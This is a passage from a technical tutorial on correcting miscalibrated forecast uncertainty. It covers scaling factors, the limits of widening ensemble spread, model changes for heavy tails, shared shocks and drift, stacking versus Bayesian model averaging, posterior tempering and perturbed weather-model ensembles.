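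More detailed corrections need more data. Estimating one factor from 100 normal errors worsens the expected log score by about 0.005, compared with an improvement of about 0.05 in the demand example. Estimating ten factors, each from ten weeks, would worsen it by about 0.07. Laves and colleagues saw this effect on their smallest dataset, which had 600 calibration images. Recalibrating with a small neural network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36, while scaling raised it only to 0.15. For the age estimates, with 2,000 calibration images, the small network did at least as well as scaling.

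Wibbeke and colleagues found that recalibration worsened several metrics in some of their tests. They had not first checked whether the models needed it, and some models may already have been calibrated.

Heavy tails can make the scaling factor much too large. If two z-scores of 5 raise an otherwise correct model's ZMS to 1.5 over 100 weeks, scaling will widen every interval by 22%, and the 50% intervals will contain about 59% of ordinary outcomes. In the elastic-property data described earlier, where five errors pushed the ZMS to about 820, scaling would multiply every standard deviation by 29. Pernot expects heavy tails to affect recalibration methods based on averages like the ZMS, as well as calibration tests.

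The analyst can reduce the influence of extreme errors by basing the factor on the median squared z-score, which should be about 0.45 for normal errors. This corrects the typical interval but still understates the risk of a very large error.

### When a wider spread is the wrong correction

A correction can make predicted and realised variance match and still be wrong. Dirkson and Buehner show this with the ensemble described earlier, which doubles every departure from normal conditions and has a variance of 0.4 and an MSE of 1.0. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 to each member makes the spread match the error and flattens the rank histogram, but it doesn't correct the doubling.

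However, the members already varied too much from one forecast to another, and the noise makes this worse. Their climatological variance rises from 4 to 4.6, compared with 1 for the truth. The correlation between a member and the truth falls from 0.90 to about 0.84.

In a large ensemble, the effect of the added noise depends on the ensemble mean. When the mean is at its normal value of 0, the expected squared error is only 0.1. The original variance of 0.4 was already too large for those days, and the added noise raises it to 1.0. When the mean is 3, the expected squared error is about 2.35, so even the increased variance is too small.

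This harm would not show up in an average score, because widening slightly improves the continuous ranked probability score, from 0.59 to 0.56. Halving the departures instead would lower the score to 0.18, so a forecaster who compared only the scores before and after widening would miss most of the possible improvement.

Dirkson and Buehner also examined many other ensembles, using a method that rescales the ensemble mean and the members' deviations from it separately. When the spread exceeded the error, the right correction always included reducing the spread. Some ensembles needed less spread even when the spread was already smaller than the error. Increasing the spread was certain to be right only if the members' climatological variance was correct, or if it was too small and the members were more strongly correlated with each other than with the truth.

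The analyst should therefore check the forecasts before widening their intervals, for example by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. In the ensemble example, the slope would be 0.5. EMOS estimates this slope as part of its correction, so it would halve the departures, whereas a correction that only scales the variance would multiply it by 2.5.

Correcting a constant bias matters in the same way. In the previous section, the demand model's busy-week forecasts were too low by 1.5 units on average, and the errors varied around that bias with a variance of 9.15. Widening the interval to match the MSE of 11.4 would put its upper limit 6.6 units above the forecast. If the errors around the bias are normal, a planner who stocked up to that limit would run out in about one busy week in 22. Raising the forecast by 1.5 units and using the variance of 9.15 would put the limit 7.4 units above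 the original forecast. The planner would then run out in one busy week in 40, and the interval would be about 10% narrower.

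## Changing the model so that it expects larger errors

Changing the model takes more work than recalibration, but it can improve the forecasts if the analyst knows what is wrong. In the demand example, the MSE in busy weeks was 11.4. One possible explanation was that forecasts were 3.3 units too low in promotion weeks and 0.3 too high in holiday weeks. If so, estimating the two effects separately would remove the average bias, which added 2.25 to the MSE, and the variation in bias, which added 3.24. The MSE would fall to 5.91, close to the 6 that the model predicted, whereas a scaling factor would leave the errors as large as before.

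Changing the model is also safer than rescaling its predicted variance when forecasts go beyond past conditions. Suppose the effect of a promotion varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 units per percentage point of discount, and the noise variance is 4. At the usual discount of 10%, the varying effect adds (0.1 × 10)² = 1 to the variance. A model that ignores it needs a scaling factor of 1.25, which raises its predicted variance from 4 to 5. At a discount of 30%, the effect adds 9, so the expected squared error is 13, but the rescaled model still predicts 5.

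A single factor also cannot correct for missing correlations. For the 50 shops with shared weekly shocks, the ratio of squared error to predicted variance was 1.02 for one shop and about 25 for the total, so no single factor would correct both.

### Matching the change to the cause

| Cause | Change to the model | Effect on the predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters treated as known | Keep all the posterior draws | Adds the variance of the mean across draws |
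| Rare, very large errors | Noise with heavier tails | Widens the most extreme intervals |
| Noise that differs between cases | Noise variance that depends on the inputs | Raises it in some cases and lowers it in others |
| Effects that vary | A new effect for each case | Adds variance wherever the effect applies |
| Shared shocks | A common term for each week | Adds covariance, which matters for totals |
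| Change over time | Parameters that drift | Adds variance that grows with the horizon |
| Remaining systematic error | A term for model error | Adds most variance far from past inputs |

Keeping all the draws raised the predicted variance from 2.5 to 6 in the busy week examined earlier.

If the errors have heavy tails, the analyst can replace normal noise with a t-distribution. With 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the 99% interval is 21% wider than a normal one, the 95% interval is only 2% wider, and the 80% interval is 11% narrower. If the model estimates the degrees of freedom, the prior should keep them safely above 2, because the variance is infinite at 2 or below.

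For skewed errors, Chatfield suggests modelling the logarithm of the outcome. Converting the ends of a 95% interval back to the original units preserves its coverage, but converting the point forecast back biases it. If the logarithm of demand is normal with variance 0.04 and median demand is 12, the converted forecast is 12 but mean demand is 12 × e^0.02 = 12.24.

Noise that varies with the inputs needs its own equation, such as:

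ln(noise variance) = a + b × busy

Here "busy" is 1 in busy weeks and 0 otherwise, and the logarithm keeps the variance positive. This can widen the intervals for busy weeks but not calm ones. However, the estimate is imprecise, since a variance estimated from 50 normally distributed errors has a standard error of about 20%.

An effect that varies needs a different term in the model. In the earlier example of a promotion effect that was randomly 2 or −2, a single noise variance of 3 was too large in ordinary weeks and too small in promotion weeks. If the model draws a new effect for each promotion from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, its predicted variance becomes 5 in promotion weeks and 1 in ordinary weeks, which is correct for both.

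To account for shared shocks, the model can split each shop's error into a shock common to all shops that week and noise specific to that shop. If each part has a variance of 2, the predicted variance for one shop is still 4, but the predicted variance for the total of 50 shops rises from 200 to 50² × 2 + 50 × 2 = 5,100.

Letting the parameters drift makes the model give less weight to old data. In the earlier example of slow change, where the weekly drift had a variance of 0.1 and the noise a variance of 4, a model with a constant average had an expected squared error of 17.4 after 400 weeks. Suppose the model includes the drift, and let P be the variance of its estimate of average demand just before a new week. Observing that week reduces P to 4P ÷ (P + 4), and the drift then adds 0.1. These two changes balance when P is 0.68. The expected squared error is then 4.68 for next week and 5.88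 for 13 weeks ahead, and the model predicts the correct variance at both horizons.

The choice between a fixed and a drifting average can matter more than parameter uncertainty. Chatfield describes two models that plausibly fitted the same series, one that returned to a stable average and one that did not. The second had much wider intervals, which were more realistic because the series rose sharply near the end. He warns that analysts sometimes mistake wide intervals for a failure of the model. He also doubts that any method will work well after a sudden change in structure.

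When the analyst suspects a systematic error but can't describe it, the model can include an unknown error that is similar for similar inputs. Suppose this error has a variance of 3, and its exact value at one input is known from past data. If the error at a new input has a correlation of 0.9 with the known error, its remaining variance is 3 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.57. If the correlation is 0.3, the remaining variance is 2.73. The predicted variance therefore grows as forecasts move away from past conditions. But past data contain little information about how large the error could become far from those conditions, so the analyst has to judge this.

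### Averaging over several models

If several models are plausible, the analyst can average their predictive distributions. Suppose model k has weight wₖ, mean mₖ and variance vₖ, and the combined forecast m is the weighted average of the means. If model k is right, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is vₖ + (mₖ − m)², for the same reason as with posterior draws. Averaging over the models gives:

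combined variance = weighted average of vₖ + weighted average of (mₖ − m)²

For example, one model with a fixed promotion effect forecasts 10 units with a variance of 4. A second model, whose promotion effect depends on the season, forecasts 16 with a variance of 6. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 13. The average variance within the models is 5 and the variance between their means is 3² = 9, so the combined variance is 14. If the first model has 90% of the weight, the combined forecast is 10.6 and the combined variance is 4.2 + 3.24 = 7.44.

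The weights therefore affect the error estimate as well as the forecast. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the average likelihood of the data under its prior for the parameters. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that this works when one of the models is true. When none is, all the weight eventually goes to the model closest to the truth.

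They demonstrate this with outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the right variance, but their means are fixed at 1, 2 and so on up to 8. The log-likelihood of each observation is on average 0.1 higher under the model centred on 3 than under the one centred on 4. After 1,000 observations the total difference averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the model centred on 3 almost always gets practically all the weight. After 100 observations the average difference and its standard deviation are both 10. The weight is usually concentrated on one model by then, but in about one dataset in six the model centred on 4 is ahead of the one centred on 3.

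A model's posterior probability also depends on choices that hardly affect its forecasts. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and widening its prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 barely changes the model's forecasts but divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. Adding duplicates of a model to the list raises the total weight that model receives.

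### Choosing weights by predictive performance

Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the best forecasts of held-out outcomes:

1. For each model, calculate the probability density it gives to every observation when that observation is left out of the fit.
2. For a given set of weights, average these densities across the models.
3. Choose the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that maximise the average logarithm of the combined density.

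For weekly demand, the densities should come from rolling-origin forecasts, so that no model uses later weeks.

In the example with eight models, stacking had a better average log score than Bayesian model averaging except in extremely small samples, but it still could not reproduce the true distribution. A mixture of 60% of the model centred on 3 and 40% of the one centred on 4 has the right mean, 3.4, but its variance is 1 + 0.24 = 1.24 instead of 1, so stacking would be slightly underconfident here. Bayesian model averaging would be slightly overconfident, because once it settles on the model centred on 3, it predicts a variance of 1 but has an expected squared error of 1.16. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, notes more generally that a weighted mix cannot reproduce a truth formed in another way, such as by adding independent random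 quantities.

The weights must be chosen for the whole distribution. An older form of stacking instead chooses them to minimise the squared error of the combined point forecast. In this example, weights of 66% on the model centred on 1 and 34% on the one centred on 8 also give a forecast of about 3.4, but the combined variance is about 12.

Yao and colleagues also tested 15 regressions, each using only one of the 15 predictors that affected the outcome. Stacking generally gave the best forecasts, even in small samples. In another test, where one candidate was the true model, stacking was unstable when data were very scarce. They found the leave-one-out estimates poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Where practical, they prefer to build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. If all the candidates omit the same noise or shocks and their forecasts agree,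 no set of weights can make up for the omission.

### Giving the data less weight

Another approach, called tempering, keeps the model but raises the likelihood to a power α below 1 before combining it with the prior. The result, called a power posterior, is wider than the ordinary posterior.

The earlier normal model, with an unknown mean, a noise variance fixed at 1 and a true variance of 4, shows how this affects the predicted variance. With a flat prior and n observations, the posterior variance of the mean is 1/(αn), so:

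predicted variance = 1 + 1/(αn)

expected squared error = 4 + 4/n

Setting α to 1/4 makes the posterior variance 4/n, which is the variance of an average of n observations, so tempering corrects the uncertainty about the mean. But the model's noise variance is still 1, so with 100 observations the predicted variance is only 1.04, while the expected squared error is 4.04.

Closing the whole gap would require α = 1 ÷ (3n + 4), which is 1/304 for 100 observations and 1/3,004 for 1,000. The data would then count as only about a third of one observation in estimating the mean, however much the analyst collected. Unless the prior were flat, it would heavily influence the forecast.

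Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found a similar pattern in simulated regressions. The model's noise variance was fixed at 1, but omitting a predictor raised the true error variance to 2. When they chose α by cross-validating the log score, it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grew from 100 to 5,000. When they chose α by the forecasts' squared error, which does not depend on the predicted variance, it seemed to settle at a constant.

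With enough data, the choice of α within any fixed range above zero makes almost no difference to the forecasts. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove this under general conditions in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, whether or not the model is right. As data accumulate, the posterior for every α in the range concentrates on the same best-fitting parameter values, so the predictive distribution approaches that of the single best-fitting model, and tempering won't correct any miscalibration in that model.

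They mention a remedy by Wu and Martin that also tempers the model's distribution for new outcomes. For normal noise, raising the density to the power 1/4 and rescaling it multiplies the variance by 4. In the example, using 1/4 for both steps gives a predicted variance of 4 + 4/n, exactly the expected squared error. Most of the increase comes from tempering the distribution for new outcomes, which resembles recalibration with a scaling factor.

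Tempering can still help in small samples or with models that overfit. Zafar and Nicholls used it on a model of how word meanings change, choosing the lowest power that passed a posterior predictive check. Predictions improved in every example they studied, but they say cases in which their method fails are easy to construct.

### Posteriors designed for prediction

In 2025, McLatchie and colleagues proposed predictively oriented posteriors, which can stay wide however much data there is. An ordinary posterior balances closeness to the prior against the average fit of individual parameter values. A predictively oriented posterior replaces that average with the fit of the combined forecast.

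The difference lies in whether the calculation takes logarithms before or after averaging. Suppose outcomes are near 2 half the time and near −2 the other half, and the model assumes a single mean with a noise variance of 1. For an outcome of exactly 2 or −2, the log densities are:

| Posterior for the mean | Average of the log densities | Log of the average density |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | −2.92 | −2.92 |
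| Half at 2, half at −2 | −4.92 | −1.61 |

The ordinary criterion gives a higher, and so better, score to a mean of 0, although outcomes near 0 are rare, while the predictive criterion gives a higher score to the split, which matches the data. Liu and colleagues show that the computation changes too. Every observation has equal weight in fitting an ordinary posterior, but with the predictive criterion an observation has more influence on the parameter values that explain it better than the combined forecast does.

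In the example with a true variance of 4, the best combined forecast spreads the mean over a normal distribution with variance 3. Adding the model's noise variance of 1 gives the correct total of 4. With enough data, a predictively oriented posterior using the log score approaches this distribution over the mean. If the true variance were 0.5, spreading the mean would not help, because it can only add to the noise variance of 1.

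McLatchie and colleagues tested a normal model with a fixed variance of 1 on one distribution it could match and three it could not. Their posterior behaved much like a conventional posterior in the first case and still gave reasonable predictive distributions in the other three. They prove that coverage approaches the stated level if some mixture of the model's distributions matches the true distribution. Otherwise, some error remains even with unlimited data.

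They also predicted the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression. At stated levels above 90%, the ordinary posterior's intervals consistently contained the true redshift less often than they should have, while the new posterior's intervals came much closer to their stated levels. But the sampling method is slow and needs careful tuning, and simple versions of it are infeasible for models with many parameters.

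Forecasting totals from these posteriors also requires care. In the normal example, the variance of 3 stands in for noise that is independent from week to week. If the analyst used a single draw of the mean for all 100 weeks, as with an ordinary posterior, the variance of the total would be 100² × 3 + 100 = 30,100. Drawing a new mean for each week gives the correct variance, 100 × (3 + 1) = 400.

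### Perturbed weather ensembles

Weather forecasters add variance to an ensemble by changing the starting conditions or the forecasting model for each member. ECMWF does both in its 50-member ensemble. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Aardvark Weather, a machine-learning model that works directly from satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements. They added learned noise to the stage that estimates the current atmosphere, and dropout to the stage that forecasts from it. Seven noise samples with seven dropout runs each gave 49 members. They then retrained both stages with the continuous ranked probability score.

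The spread-skill ratio was 1.03 after one day and 0.93 after ten, with no recalibration. The ensemble mean's RMSE was on average 11% lower than the original single forecast's. Although the ensemble was well calibrated, its continuous ranked probability score was 71% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble after one day and 9% to 17% worse by day ten.

The law of total variance divides the spread between the two sources. Differences between the averages for the seven noise samples measure uncertainty about the starting state, and differences among forecasts from the same noise sample measure uncertainty from the forecasting stage. Only 13% of the variance after one day came from the starting state. This is probably too low, since the spread-skill ratio of the starting estimates was 0.60. When Almeida and colleagues trained a comparable forecasting stage on starting estimates without noise, the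 starting state's share rose from 14% to 25%. The dropout had partly made up for missing uncertainty about the starting state, so the total spread was more reliable than its division between the two sources.

Adamov and colleagues changed the model weights at random, which needs no retraining, but the best place to make the changes differed between models, so each new model needs its own search. The ensembles had too little spread at short horizons. Starting each member from a different estimate of the atmosphere helped, raising one model's ratio for sea-level pressure after 24 hours from 0.65 to 0.79.

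They also tried to correct the spread of the spatial mean by drawing new weight noise every 20 steps. This raised SFNO's ratio after ten days from 0.66 to 0.83, but lowered AIFS's only from 2.54 to 2.50.

### Testing the changed model

As with recalibration, the analyst should repeat the held-out test on outcomes that did not guide the change. The new test should cover calm weeks, busy weeks and totals separately. It should also include the old model with a scaling factor, to show whether changing the model gave a better log score than scaling it.

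With 50 new busy weeks and independent normal errors, a correct model would have a ZMS between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests. If the true ZMS were still 1.9, the test would detect the problem about nine times in ten. But at ten busy weeks a year, collecting 50 would take five years. The analyst could instead test the same change on other products, as long as their past errors weren't used to design it.
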